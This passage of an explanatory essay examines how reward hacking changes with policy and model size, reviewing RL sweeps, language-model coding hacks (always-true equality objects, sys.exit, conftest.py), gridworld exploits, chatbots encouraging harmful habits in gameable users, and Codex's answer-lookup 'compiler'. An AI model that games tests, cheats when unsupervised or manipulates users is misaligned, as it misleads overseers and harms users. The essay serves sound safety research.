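Experimenters can test this directly by training a small network to imitate a large policy that games the proxy, then measuring the proxy reward the small network earns. If the imitator also stops on the ramp and scores higher than the small policies that merged, then size was not what kept those policies from gaming the proxy. If it cannot copy the exploit well enough to score higher, the size limit is preventing gaming, as its designers hoped.

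A related problem is that Pan and colleagues always scaled actor and critic together, so their larger policies also learned from larger critics. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five control tasks. The best policy width depended on the task, and policies that were too narrow or too wide did much worse, but widening the critic had no apparent downside. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the best results came from policies with 16 to 32 units per layer and critics with 256. If a larger critic led training to the exploit in the merge, capping only the policy's size would not have prevented it.

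Parameter count is also a crude measure of what a network can do. A network with 4 layers of 2,048 units has about 35 million parameters, while one with 32 layers of 256 units has about 2 million. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared width with depth in three tasks, and in all three a network with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed the widest 4-layer network. If a sweep varies both width and depth, ranking its policies by parameter count could therefore put them in the wrong order of capability. For policies that learn from pixels, as in Riverraid, enlarging the network can even worsen performance. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces much of this loss to the layer that combines the features extracted from the image.

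The four cases without harm are ambiguous for the same reasons. The flaw may be benign, as the penalty on shooting mostly was, or the exploit may need a larger network, longer training or a better algorithm than the sweep included. The sweep does show that, with a fixed proxy and a standard training method, making policies larger can turn a reward that works into one that fails.

### Why small policies give no warning

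When true reward falls a little with each increase in policy size, as in the glucose task, developers can stop before it falls far. A transition gives them no trend to follow. For example, suppose that honest work and an exploit both earn more proxy reward as policies grow, but the exploit improves faster. Honest work's true reward equals its proxy reward, the exploit's true reward is always 1, and training finds whichever behaviour earns more proxy reward.

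| Weights in the policy | Proxy reward for honest work | Proxy reward for the exploit | Behaviour learned | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0 | Honest work | 4 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 2.5 | Honest work | 5 |
| 100,000 | 6 | 5 | Honest work | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 7.5 | Exploit | 1 |

A developer who had trained only the three smaller policies would see true reward rise by 1 at each step and predict 7 for the largest, but the largest earns 1. Measuring the small policies more precisely would not improve the prediction, because they all do the task as intended and their scores contain no information about the exploit. The largest policy's proxy reward gives little warning either, since it is 7.5 where the trend predicts 7.

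If both trends are straight lines between the last two rows, the exploit starts to earn more proxy reward than honest work at about 460,000 weights. Both earn about 6.7 at that point, so training switches to the exploit without losing proxy reward, while true reward drops from 6.7 to 1. In the actual sweep, Pan and colleagues found that proxy reward also rose rapidly at the thresholds, which would happen if an exploit earned little until the policy could carry it out completely.

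A prediction requires the values in the exploit column, which an ordinary sweep never measures. Experimenters could obtain them by making small policies attempt the exploit, for example by rewarding it directly, and tracking how the exploit's proxy reward grows with policy size. This only works for exploits they have already thought of. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from visible trends will not catch every case, and proposed detectors that compare a new policy's behaviour with that of a trusted one.

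Behaviour can also change suddenly with network size when the reward is not misspecified. Wang and colleagues trained simulated bodies to reach goals and found that performance often jumped at particular network depths, such as 8 layers in one maze and 64 in another. A humanoid with a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards the goal, while one with 16 layers walked upright. In a harder maze, a humanoid with 64 layers struggled at a wall, while one with 256 layers learned to vault over it. If useful skills can appear this abruptly, some exploits that depend on skill probably do too.

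But some apparent thresholds are partly artefacts of training only one policy per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of random seeds to train transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers. They then tested the networks on longer numbers than those used in training. Most runs either clearly succeeded or clearly failed. Success first became possible at a fairly small size, and the share of successful runs then grew gradually, but the most common result stayed poor until a larger size and then jumped. Depending on the seed, performance could rise smoothly or sharply over the same range of sizes.

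Exploits might well follow the same pattern. If so, a sweep with one run per size could show a sharp threshold at a million weights even though a tenth of the policies with 100,000 weights would also have gamed the reward. The size just below an observed transition would therefore be a poor safety limit.

Later work is mixed on how predictable gaming is. In language models, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a size threshold in one environment, whereas *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that exploitation rose by similar amounts at three model sizes. Before a full training run, *SimHack* (2026) predicts when gaming will begin, and its predictions carried over to models of other sizes. It learns the dynamics of gaming from reference runs rather than extrapolating from policies that behave well. It is meant to predict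 onset and compare the risk of different training set-ups, not to reproduce a full run in detail.

### What a sound sweep needs

Pan and colleagues do not say how many seeds they used at each size, so it is hard to tell whether their transitions would move if someone repeated the experiment. A few seeds are enough to find a common exploit but can easily miss a rare one. If 10% of runs at some size would game the reward, five runs have a 59% chance of missing it, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At 95% confidence, five runs without gaming are compatible with a gaming rate as high as 45%.

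Experimenters should also report every run, or at least the share that gamed the reward, because averages and medians can mislead. In one of the merge experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, which added a penalty for departing from the base policy, the median true reward over five seeds was −1,350, better than the base policy's −2,280. But the standard deviation was 30,280, roughly what three runs near −1,000 and two near −60,000 would produce. A developer who saw only the median would think the penalty had worked, even though about two of the five runs had probably ended with a car parked on the ramp.

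If each policy in a sweep is ten times larger than the last, the sweep can locate a transition only to within a factor of ten. Experimenters can start with coarse spacing as long as they then fill in the sizes around any drop in true reward. They should also test policies well above the size they plan to use. If true reward collapses at twice the planned size, the developer has little margin, and a sweep that stopped at the planned size would miss this. It also helps to vary width and depth separately, and to vary the actor while holding the critic fixed.

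Experimenters must keep the true reward out of training and out of decisions about when to stop and which version of a policy to save. If they save the version with the best true reward at each policy size, they discard the gaming they were trying to measure. They should also record each part of the true reward separately and watch the policies act, since no one could have told from a single average that the plane in Riverraid was sitting still.

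Training a second set of policies directly on the true reward at each size makes the results much easier to interpret. If those policies also get worse as they grow, the larger networks are hard to train and the proxy may not be the cause. If they improve while the policies trained on the proxy decline, the flaw in the proxy is the likely cause. This control is impossible when training on the true reward would take too many resources, but it is usually feasible in a simulator.

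Larger policies often learn faster, so a comparison after a fixed number of steps may catch them at a later stage of the same learning process. *RN-D* (2026) widened only the actor, from 64 to 512 units. On a simulated humanoid, wider actors learned faster, but the widest ended with returns similar to the others' or slightly lower. Stopping the sweep early would have overstated the effect of size. Experimenters should therefore give every policy at least the same number of steps and continue until the learning curves level off. Andrychowicz and colleagues warn that varying one choice while fixing others that interact with it can mislead, so each size may need its own learning rate, with the same amount of tuning for each.

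Researchers who save policies throughout training can also compare the true reward of small and large policies at the same proxy reward. Suppose a small policy reaches a proxy score of 6 after ten million steps and a large one reaches it after two million. If both have a true reward of 5, the large policy has so far only learned faster, and the small one may still game the reward if training continues. If the small policy has a true reward of 5 and the large one has 1, they have found different ways to earn the same score, and size has changed what the policy learned.

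## Reading sweeps over language-model size

The small networks in the 2022 sweep started from random weights. Language models have already been pretrained on text before reinforcement learning begins, and many have also been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Larger and smaller models therefore differ in how they behave at the start of reinforcement learning, as well as in what they could learn from it. This may be why results vary so much across sweeps over language-model size. Larger models gamed the reward more in some experiments and less in others, and in a few experiments size made almost no difference.

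### Two flat results

The first sweep of this kind found very little effect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies against a reward model, which is a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Paying people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the study used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (6B) as the true reward. It then used that model's preferences to train much smaller reward models as proxies. The policies were GPT-3 models of 1.2B and 6B parameters, already fine-tuned on human-written answers.

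The 6B policy started with a higher true reward and gained less from training. But for both policies, the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting policy, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same. This held for proxies with 12 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues found this counterintuitive, since one might expect a larger policy to overoptimise much faster.

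Their tentative explanation treats this kind of training as Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior. In the standard version of that argument, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the starting policy's probability of giving answer y, and r(y) is the proxy reward for that answer. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so the policy's size matters only through π₀. If a larger model is mainly better at imitating the human demonstrations, the reward will shift both models in much the same way.

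For example, suppose an exploit earns 3 points more than an honest answer and β is 1. Training multiplies the exploit's odds by e³, or about 20. An exploit that made up 1% of answers before training makes up 17% afterwards, whatever the size of the model. If the larger model started at 0.1%, it would end at 2%. So the argument implies that models of different sizes will game equally only when the exploit is equally common before training.

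Gao and colleagues tested only two model sizes, a factor of five apart, and acknowledged that a fuller sweep might reveal a trend. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned against extrapolating to models that could.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* extends the flat result to 32B. Its policies answered medical questions, each with a rubric, a weighted checklist of what a good answer should contain. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly error-prone model, set the proxy reward by marking which items an answer satisfied. Three much stronger models then checked the same items. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share of GPT-4o-mini's newly credited items that all three stronger models rejected. This share began near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points at 7B, 14B and 32B alike.

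The errors took little skill to exploit. In the main 7B runs, about a third of them were credits for answers that met only one of an item's two requirements. Another fifth were credits for answers that were merely on the right topic. Any model in the sweep can write a vaguely relevant answer, which is probably why the larger ones had no advantage. However, the measure doesn't show how much exploitation occurred, since a policy that gained a hundred new credits could have the same share of bad ones as a policy that gained ten.

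### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

The effect of size can also depend on the details of the reward. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write short stories. For each prompt the policy wrote two stories, a judge picked the better one, and training made stories like it more likely. The policies ranged from 0.6B to 8B parameters, and the judge always had 4B. There were two kinds of judge, one that reasoned in writing before giving its verdict and one that gave only the verdict.

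A separate 32B judge, trained to predict which stories Reddit users had voted for, supplied the true reward. The researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. Runs lasted about 460 steps.

| Policy size | When true reward peaked under the reasoning judge | How much higher the peak was under the answer-only judge |
|---|---|---|
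| 0.6B | Near the end | −35 |
| 1.7B | Near the end | +113 |
| 4B | About step 320 | +135 |
| 8B | About step 130 | +302 |

Larger policies did better under the answer-only judge. Under the reasoning judge, the 8B policy still reached the highest peak in true reward, but its true reward started to fall less than a third of the way through the run. A developer who could measure true reward and stop at the peak would therefore choose the 8B policy with either judge, while one who had to train for a fixed 460 steps without that measure would have more reason to prefer a small policy.

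The later decline was large. In one run with a 4B policy and a reasoning judge, that judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the policy's true rating fell from 803 to 501. Given that 302-point drop, the 32B judge would prefer the step-320 policy's stories to the step-460 policy's about 85% of the time.

Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but their experiment does not identify the mechanism. The same pattern would appear if larger policies learned faster in general. In that case, the 1.7B policy might also have declined if training had continued to step 1,000. A developer could not have spotted the problem by testing the judges first, because the reasoning judges were the more accurate kind at every size on a fixed set of human-written stories.

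The good results under the answer-only judge are also somewhat suspect. The 32B judge belongs to the same model family as the smaller judges and also answers without reasoning, so it may share their biases. When a different large model compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred those from answer-only training in just 42 of 80 cases. At its peak, one 4B policy trained with an answer-only judge opened 94% of its stories with the same line. Some of the apparent benefit of size could therefore be gaming that the 32B judge did not detect. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and each policy's curve comes from a single run, so the experiment does not show that reasoning itself caused the difference.

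### Exploits that take programming knowledge

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, gaming rises steeply with model size. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on about 3,200 competitive programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete test script with three known weaknesses, and the true reward was the share it passed in a complete script. The models saw the problem statements but not the tests or any description of the weaknesses.

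Each exploit requires specific knowledge of Python. A program can return an object whose equality check always returns true, so it matches whatever answer the test expects. It can call sys.exit, which may end the test process before the script records a failure. Or it can add a conftest.py file, which the testing tool loads automatically and which can change how the tests run.

The experimenters counted an output as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and less than 0.1 on the true reward. After the same training, the hack rate was 0.08 at 1.5B parameters, 0.48 at 7B and 0.65 at 14B.

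They describe this as a threshold-like pattern, but three sizes can't establish a threshold. The hack rate rose by 0.40 from 1.5B to 7B, which is about 2.2 doublings, or 0.18 per doubling. It rose by another 0.17 in the single doubling from 7B to 14B. Plotted against the logarithm of size, the three results lie almost exactly on a straight line, which is consistent with a steady increase. The experimenters list a 32B model among those they trained, but their size comparison stops at 14B, so it doesn't show whether the increase continues.

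The low hack rate at 1.5B is ambiguous too. A hack has to pass most of the proxy tests, so a model that fails every test has a hack rate of zero even though it has solved no tasks legitimately.

When a model is evaluated matters as much here as it did for the story writers. The 14B model's pass rate on the complete tests rose to 0.49 around step 100, then fell to 0.12. Sustained hacking began only around step 164, so the model would have looked successful in a sweep that ended at step 100.

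To check that the result was not specific to Qwen, the experimenters trained base models from three families at 7B to 8B, and the hack rates all fell between 0.45 and 0.50. Other work found bigger differences between models of similar size. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained three 7B or 8B models identically on a number puzzle with a gameable reward, then tested them on ordinary programming problems. The two Qwen2.5 models gamed 41% and 38% of those problems, while Qwen3-8B, the largest of the three, gamed 17%. In a sweep that takes its small models from one family and its large ones from another, a difference of that kind could easily look like an effect of size.

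### Exploits that every size finds

Some exploits are so easy that even the smallest models learn them. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted small grid puzzles from a 2017 safety benchmark into text and trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B on them. The prompt shows the grid and lists the possible moves but doesn't explain the goal.

In the Boat Race puzzle, the designers want the agent to complete laps of a track. The proxy gives points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, so an agent can also collect points by stepping on and off a single arrow. Models of every size learned to do this. At 7B and 14B, the proxy reward settled at about 22 while the true reward ended near 0, compared with around 50 for completing laps.

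Both rewards were well below zero at all four sizes before training. At 7B, for example, the true reward rose from −23 to about 0 over training. Since the true reward never fell, this is gaming only in the looser sense.

Completing laps would have earned about as much proxy reward as the exploit. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger reasoning model tested without extra training, completed laps and earned about 24 on the proxy and 48 on the true reward. So a higher reward doesn't explain why the trained models learned the exploit. They found it immediately and, according to Çağatan and Zhao, never sampled a policy that completed laps. The training method, GRPO, generates a small group of attempts and makes the better ones more likely, so it can't reinforce behavior that appears in none of them.

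In the Absent Supervisor puzzle, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty. The true reward always subtracts the penalty, but the proxy subtracts it only when a supervisor is present. At 7B, the two runs that learned the task reached about 25 on the proxy and 10 on the true reward. At 14B, the figures were about 40 and 25. The true reward improved by 15 points with size, but the gap between the two rewards stayed at about 15, although Çağatan and Zhao describe it as narrowing. In the original benchmark, the penalty is 30 points and the supervisor is absent half the time, so a policy that takes the shortcut whenever it is unsupervised would produce an average gap of 15. If those settings still apply, the larger model became better at reaching the goal but cheated no less. A developer who looked only at the true reward would mistake this improvement for a reduction in gaming.

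The researchers tried several fixes on the smaller models, including prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves, and rewards for varied output. None led the models to the safe policy. In Absent Supervisor, an exploration prompt delayed the exploit, but the models adopted the exploit once they found it.

The 14B runs on these two puzzles ended before they had converged. Part of the failure may also be confusion about the task, because the prompt never states the goal. Telling an untrained 235B model to complete laps raised its true reward from −9 to 22, which is still less than half of what the reasoning model achieved without being told.

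Larger size did seem to help in a third puzzle, Island Navigation, where the proxy and the true reward are identical. Models up to 7B learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode early and avoids the small penalty for each further step. One 14B run learned to reach the goal instead, but other 14B runs did not do so reliably.

### When larger models give safer advice

In the most informative sweep, the effect of model size changes direction between environments. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 chat models from the Qwen1.5, Gemma, Llama and Yi families, ranging from 0.5B to 14B parameters. The proxy reward was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's prediction of how satisfied a simulated user would be with the chatbot's reply.

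Half of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning they would be pleased by a reply that was bad for them. One, for example, wants an excuse to drink to cope with work. The other half rewarded good replies. The model could use clues in the prompt to tell the two groups apart, so it could learn to exploit only the gameable users.

| Environment | Chatbot's role | Clue that a user is gameable | Exploit | Correlation between size and exploitation |
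|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | Therapist | Notes describing the user's character | Encouraging a harmful habit | −0.84 |
| Action Advice | General assistant | A tone that seeks approval | Encouraging a harmful habit the user has not yet started | +0.81 |
| Political QA | General assistant | A tone of settled political conviction | Endorsing the user's politics | +0.72 |

These are rank correlations, so +1 would mean that a larger model always exploited users more than a smaller one, and −1 would mean the reverse. Larger models were therefore much safer in Therapy Talk and much less safe in the other two environments. Leaving out any single model barely changes the first two correlations, but it can lower the Political QA correlation to 0.12.

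To measure exploitation, Eshuijs and colleagues had a separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, rate each reply for harm from 1 to 10. They subtracted the average rating for non-gameable users from the average for gameable users and used the largest gap during training as their measure. They checked 150 of the ratings against their own, and the model's ratings agreed with theirs about as well as theirs agreed with each other.

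The gap measures only selective harm, so a chatbot that encouraged every user to drink would have a gap of zero. This matters most in Action Advice and Political QA, where a model has to judge users by their tone. If small models can't do that, they may have small gaps because they treat everyone alike, even if their advice is no better. Some of the positive correlation could therefore reflect larger models' greater skill at telling users apart.

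In Therapy Talk, the 7B and 14B Qwen1.5 models exploited users far less than the 0.5B and 1.8B models, but the 4B model was an exception to this trend. Its rate of exploitation did not increase during the first half of training, then rose sharply and finished above those of both smallest models. If training had stopped halfway, the 4B model would have looked safe. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that safety training held the behaviour back at first, and that once this failed, the 4B model was more capable of exploiting users than the smaller ones were.

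Therapy Talk and Action Advice involve almost the same exploit, so the researchers looked for the source of the reversal by changing Action Advice one step at a time:

1. They told the model that it was a therapy chatbot. This alone removed the positive correlation between size and exploitation.
2. They added notes describing gameable users as vulnerable and easily persuaded. The correlation moved slightly towards the Therapy Talk result, but varied a lot between runs.
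3. They drew all users' messages from the same pool, so that tone no longer revealed who was gameable. The correlation then came close to the one in Therapy Talk.

Larger models seem better at noticing both explicit and subtle clues. Being told that the chatbot is a therapist and the user is vulnerable makes them more careful, while a hint that the user wants approval gives them something to exploit. Even the smallest chat model can write "go for it", so size probably affected how well the models read the situation rather than their ability to carry out the exploit.

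The protection in Therapy Talk came from safety training and not from size alone. The researchers also trained two 7B base models, which had been pretrained but not given instruction or safety training. Both exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size exploited users little or not at all. Two models in one environment are limited evidence, but the comparison holds size fixed, which the main sweep cannot do.

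Safety training can protect a model during later reinforcement learning because the model learns only from replies it generates itself. Each run used 600 prompts, half from gameable users, with five replies to each, so training saw 1,500 replies to gameable users. If a model encourages the harmful habit in 5% of its replies, training can reinforce about 75 harmful replies. At 0.1%, it can reinforce only one or two. This protection depends on the training method. Eshuijs and colleagues note that earlier work sampled 160 replies at a time and trained on the ten best and the ten worst, which makes the model much more likely to learn from a rare but highly rated harmful reply.

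These results suggest that developers can't reliably replace the sweep by testing models before training. The 4B, 7B and 14B Qwen models all began with a gap of zero but ended with very different gaps. Across the 11 models, exploitation before training had no statistically significant correlation with size in any environment. Most standard safety benchmarks also failed to predict the outcome. The clearest exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which predicted exploitation well in Action Advice but not in Therapy Talk.

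### What decides the direction

The Bayesian formula behind the explanation that Gao and colleagues offer helps to make sense of these results. With just two behaviours, an exploit and honest work, it becomes

log-odds of the exploit after training = log-odds before training + (exploit's reward − honest work's reward) / β.

A change in model size can affect every term on the right except β. Greater knowledge can make the exploit more common at the start, and safety training can make it rarer. Greater skill can raise the reward for honest work, which shrinks the exploit's advantage. In this invented example, β is 1 and the exploit always earns 10:

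| Model | Starting odds of the exploit | Reward for honest work | Exploit's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 to 10,000 | 2 | 23% |
| Large, without safety training | 1 to 100 | 5 | 60% |
| Large, with safety training | 1 to 10,000 | 5 | 1.5% |

The large model games the reward either more than twice as often as the small model or about a fifteenth as often, depending only on how common the exploit was at the start.

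Gaming increased with model size when the exploit was hard to find because it required unusual knowledge, such as how a Python testing tool loads its files, or a subtle reading of the user's tone. Gaming hardly changed with size when the exploit was obvious, such as stepping on and off an arrow tile or writing a loosely relevant medical answer. A size limit can therefore help only when the exploit is hard to find.

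In Therapy Talk, honest work could also earn a high reward. The simulated users gave higher ratings to replies that asked them questions, for instance, and larger models earned high rewards with much less harmful advice. The harm rating explained only 5% of the variation in reward there, compared with 29% in Action Advice and 65% in Political QA. These figures describe only the replies that the models wrote, so they may understate how much reward a harmful reply would have earned in Therapy Talk. In the coding task, by contrast, the 14B model never passed more than about half of the complete tests, which left the exploits with a large advantage. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gaming fell with size but was still present at 32B. Better honest work may be part of the reason for the fall.

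A good honest option doesn't help if training never encounters it, as in the Boat Race runs, but having one matters more as optimisation pressure increases. When β is very small, the difference in rewards outweighs any starting odds, so a model of any size will eventually favour an exploit that earns even slightly more reward, provided training occasionally samples it. The exploit's difficulty and safety training can delay this, while an honest option that earns at least as much reward removes the incentive.

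**Prior safety training can make a sweep over model size harder to interpret.** In the coding experiments, Llama 3 8B Instruct had a lower hack rate than the other instruction-tuned models of similar size, even though it was the best at answering questions about how the exploits worked. That fits the Therapy Talk result, where models of equal size behaved very differently with and without safety training. In a sweep over published chat models, the larger models in a family may have learned more from safety training than the smaller ones did. Their advantage may not carry over to base models, so a developer who plans to start from a base model should run the sweep on base models.

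## Recognising how small models fail

A small model that earns a low true reward may have gamed the proxy, or it may just be bad at the task. If it exploited a flaw in the reward, the developer should fix the flaw or restrict the model further, but a model that can't do the task probably needs to be larger. Several experiments suggest that shrinking a model changes how it fails more than it reduces gaming.

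A simple programming exercise can produce four kinds of failure. Suppose an agent has to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. The two visible tests use the lists "3, 1, 2" and "5, 4", and the four held-out tests use "1, 9", "7, 2", "−4, −2" and "2, 8, 5".

| Failure | What the program does | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude exploit | Looks up the two expected answers | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 100 points |
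| Reliance on a simple feature | Returns the first number | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 75 points |
| Unfinished work that happens to pass | Keeps a running maximum that starts at 0 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 25 points |
| Plain inability | Crashes | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 0 points |

Only the lookup table is clearly a case of gaming. Returning the first number could be a shortcut or a misunderstanding, and the running maximum is a real attempt at the task with a bug that affects lists of negative numbers. The program that crashes is useless, yet it has the smallest gap between visible and held-out scores.

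### Visible and held-out tests in SpecBench

SpecBench, which Zhao and colleagues released in May 2026, measures this gap on 30 large programming tasks. The smallest, a JSON parser, takes about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest, an operating system kernel, takes about 110,000. For each task, the agent receives a written specification, starter code and visible tests that it can run repeatedly.

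Each visible test checks one feature, while the held-out tests combine features that the specification requires to work together. In the SQL database task, for example, separate visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, but a held-out test may need all three in one query. The average task has 59 visible and 93 held-out tests, and a reference solution passes all of them.

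Zhao and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. Every model's average score on the visible tests was close to the maximum. Even the strongest models scored lower on the held-out tests, but the gap was larger for the weaker models, which passed far fewer of them. A developer who replaced a strong model with a weaker one would therefore see almost the same visible test results but get a worse program.

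Gaps also grew with task size. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it does not reliably predict the gap on any single task.

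The memorising C "compiler" came from Codex, one of the stronger agents. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE, the search procedure managing the run, had Codex revise the most promising candidates and kept whichever scored highest on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler in favour of the table.

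Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and the most severe gaps often grew. In an earlier version of the study, where agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors, the share of tasks with a visible gain but no real gain rose from 26% after 10 steps to 58% after 100. Some of those visible gains may have been legitimate, because a program can run faster in isolation without making a measurable difference to the full training run used as the real test.

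A team that chooses a small model partly to save money could spend the savings on search. In SpecBench, an OpenCode run cost about $2 on average and a Codex run about $51. For the price of one Codex run, the team could run OpenCode 25 times and keep the attempt with the best visible score. That selection adds optimisation pressure, which could cancel any protection the smaller model offered.

### Whether the gap measures gaming

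Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, but their own inspection of the programs suggests that most gaps came from ordinary engineering mistakes. Deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent had built features that worked separately but not together, or had missed unusual cases. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because the code that grouped rows couldn't find columns that a join had brought in. Weaker models produced more failures of this kind and fewer genuine solutions, so their larger gaps probably reflect worse engineering more than a greater tendency to cheat.

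A gap between visible and held-out scores can also come from tests that leave something out. Claude Opus 4.6, working under continuous human supervision, wrote a 186,000-line C compiler that passed all of GCC's "torture" tests, a demanding public collection of C programs. In SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs it should have rejected, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The torture tests contain only valid programs, so passing them did not require the compiler to detect errors. Few people would call this 14.5-point gap specification gaming.

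A small gap between visible and held-out scores doesn't prove success. On the compiler task, runs managed by AIDE had gaps ranging from 0 to 99 points, and the gaps of 0 came from compilers that didn't work at all. Developers should report the two scores separately, because the gap alone hides this kind of failure.

Zhao and colleagues separated strong models from weak ones by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects that is a poor measure of the ability to design a large program. When they grouped models by a coding benchmark instead, the weaker group again produced fewer genuine solutions. But strength did not guarantee a small gap, since Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three search procedures. The weaker models also aren't necessarily small. The models that OpenCode ran include DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, which have hundreds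 of billions of parameters or more.

One experiment in the study offers a practical way to tell a lack of incentive from a lack of skill. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the held-out tests unchanged. On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work once the visible tests rewarded it. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once. The SQL result is imprecise because that task has only 11 held-out tests, and the whole improvement amounts to about three of them.

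Reading the code also helps. Gabor and colleagues found that a language model acting as a judge was very good at recognising clear cases of gaming in short programs, and that held-out tests added little to its verdicts. Together, these checks give a rough way to tell the four failures apart:

| Failure | After changing the inputs in the visible tests | After adding harder visible tests | In the code |
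|---|---|---|---|
| Crude exploit | Visible score collapses | Held-out score stays low if the agent memorises the new tests too | Stored answers or edited tests |
| Reliance on a simple feature | Visible score falls where the feature no longer fits | Held-out score rises if the model can learn a better rule | One simple rule in place of the full task |
| Unfinished work | Visible score changes little | Held-out score rises if the model can finish the work | A genuine attempt with parts missing |
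| Plain inability | Visible score stays low | Held-out score stays low | Broken or incoherent work |

### Reliance on answer length

Some small models lean heavily on one simple feature of their training data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used direct preference optimisation and two related methods, which train a policy on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. These methods need no separate reward model. Instead, the policy has an implicit reward for each answer y, proportional to

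log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π is the trained policy and π₀ the reference policy.

For each model, Rafailov and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in this quantity the answer's length explained. Length explained the most at 1B parameters and clearly less at the two larger sizes. At every size, it explained more when the training settings kept the policy closer to the reference. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity, whether from few parameters or a tight KL limit, relies more on simple features and may go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. For example, if people preferred longer summaries because those contained more information, a model that had learned only to prefer length would add padding.

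The 1B model also overoptimised almost immediately. It moved further from the reference policy than the larger models did under the same settings, and GPT-4, which stood in for the true reward, rated its summaries much lower. The 6.9B model overoptimised less, and with one of the three methods it showed almost no overoptimisation.

The Pythia results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, whose 1.2B and 6B policies overoptimised about equally. However, Gao and colleagues kept the reward model the same when they changed the policy's size. In direct preference optimisation, the policy also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy has a cruder reward. The Pythia results therefore don't show that a small policy would exploit a given proxy more than a large one.

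The length measure also needs care because it gives the share of variance in the implicit reward that length explains, not the absolute amount. Suppose length contributes 4 units of variance in both a small and a large model, while other features contribute 4 units in the small model and 12 in the large one. Length would explain 50% of the variance in the small model and 25% in the large one, even though both reward length equally. A more direct check would compare the implicit rewards of long and short answers that independent judges consider equally good.

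Removing the simple feature may not solve the problem. When Rafailov and colleagues corrected for length in training the 2.8B model, it still overoptimised, perhaps more than before, so length was evidently not the only flaw it could exploit.

### An exploit that a small model had to see first

In an experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a chat model with half a billion parameters, the model never found an exploit that was no harder to carry out than the task itself. It had to work out sums such as 25 − 12 − 18. The program that checked its answers had a deliberate bug that made it accept both the correct answer, −5, and 55, the result of reading every minus sign as a plus. The model never gave the second kind of answer during training, so training could not reinforce the exploit.

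The experimenter then made the exploit easier to find. The prompt now showed the wrong answer as the result of "a previous attempt", along with an example of someone copying such an answer. The sums were also lengthened to eight numbers, so the model often failed when it worked them out itself. Within about five training steps, it was copying the wrong answer every time, and its accuracy had fallen from 64% to 0%.

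In a further run, the checker accepted an answer only if it came with several lines of working, but didn't check that the working was right. The model could have written fake steps and finished with the hinted number, but it did the sums instead, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. Fake working appeared in at most 6% of answers and soon disappeared.

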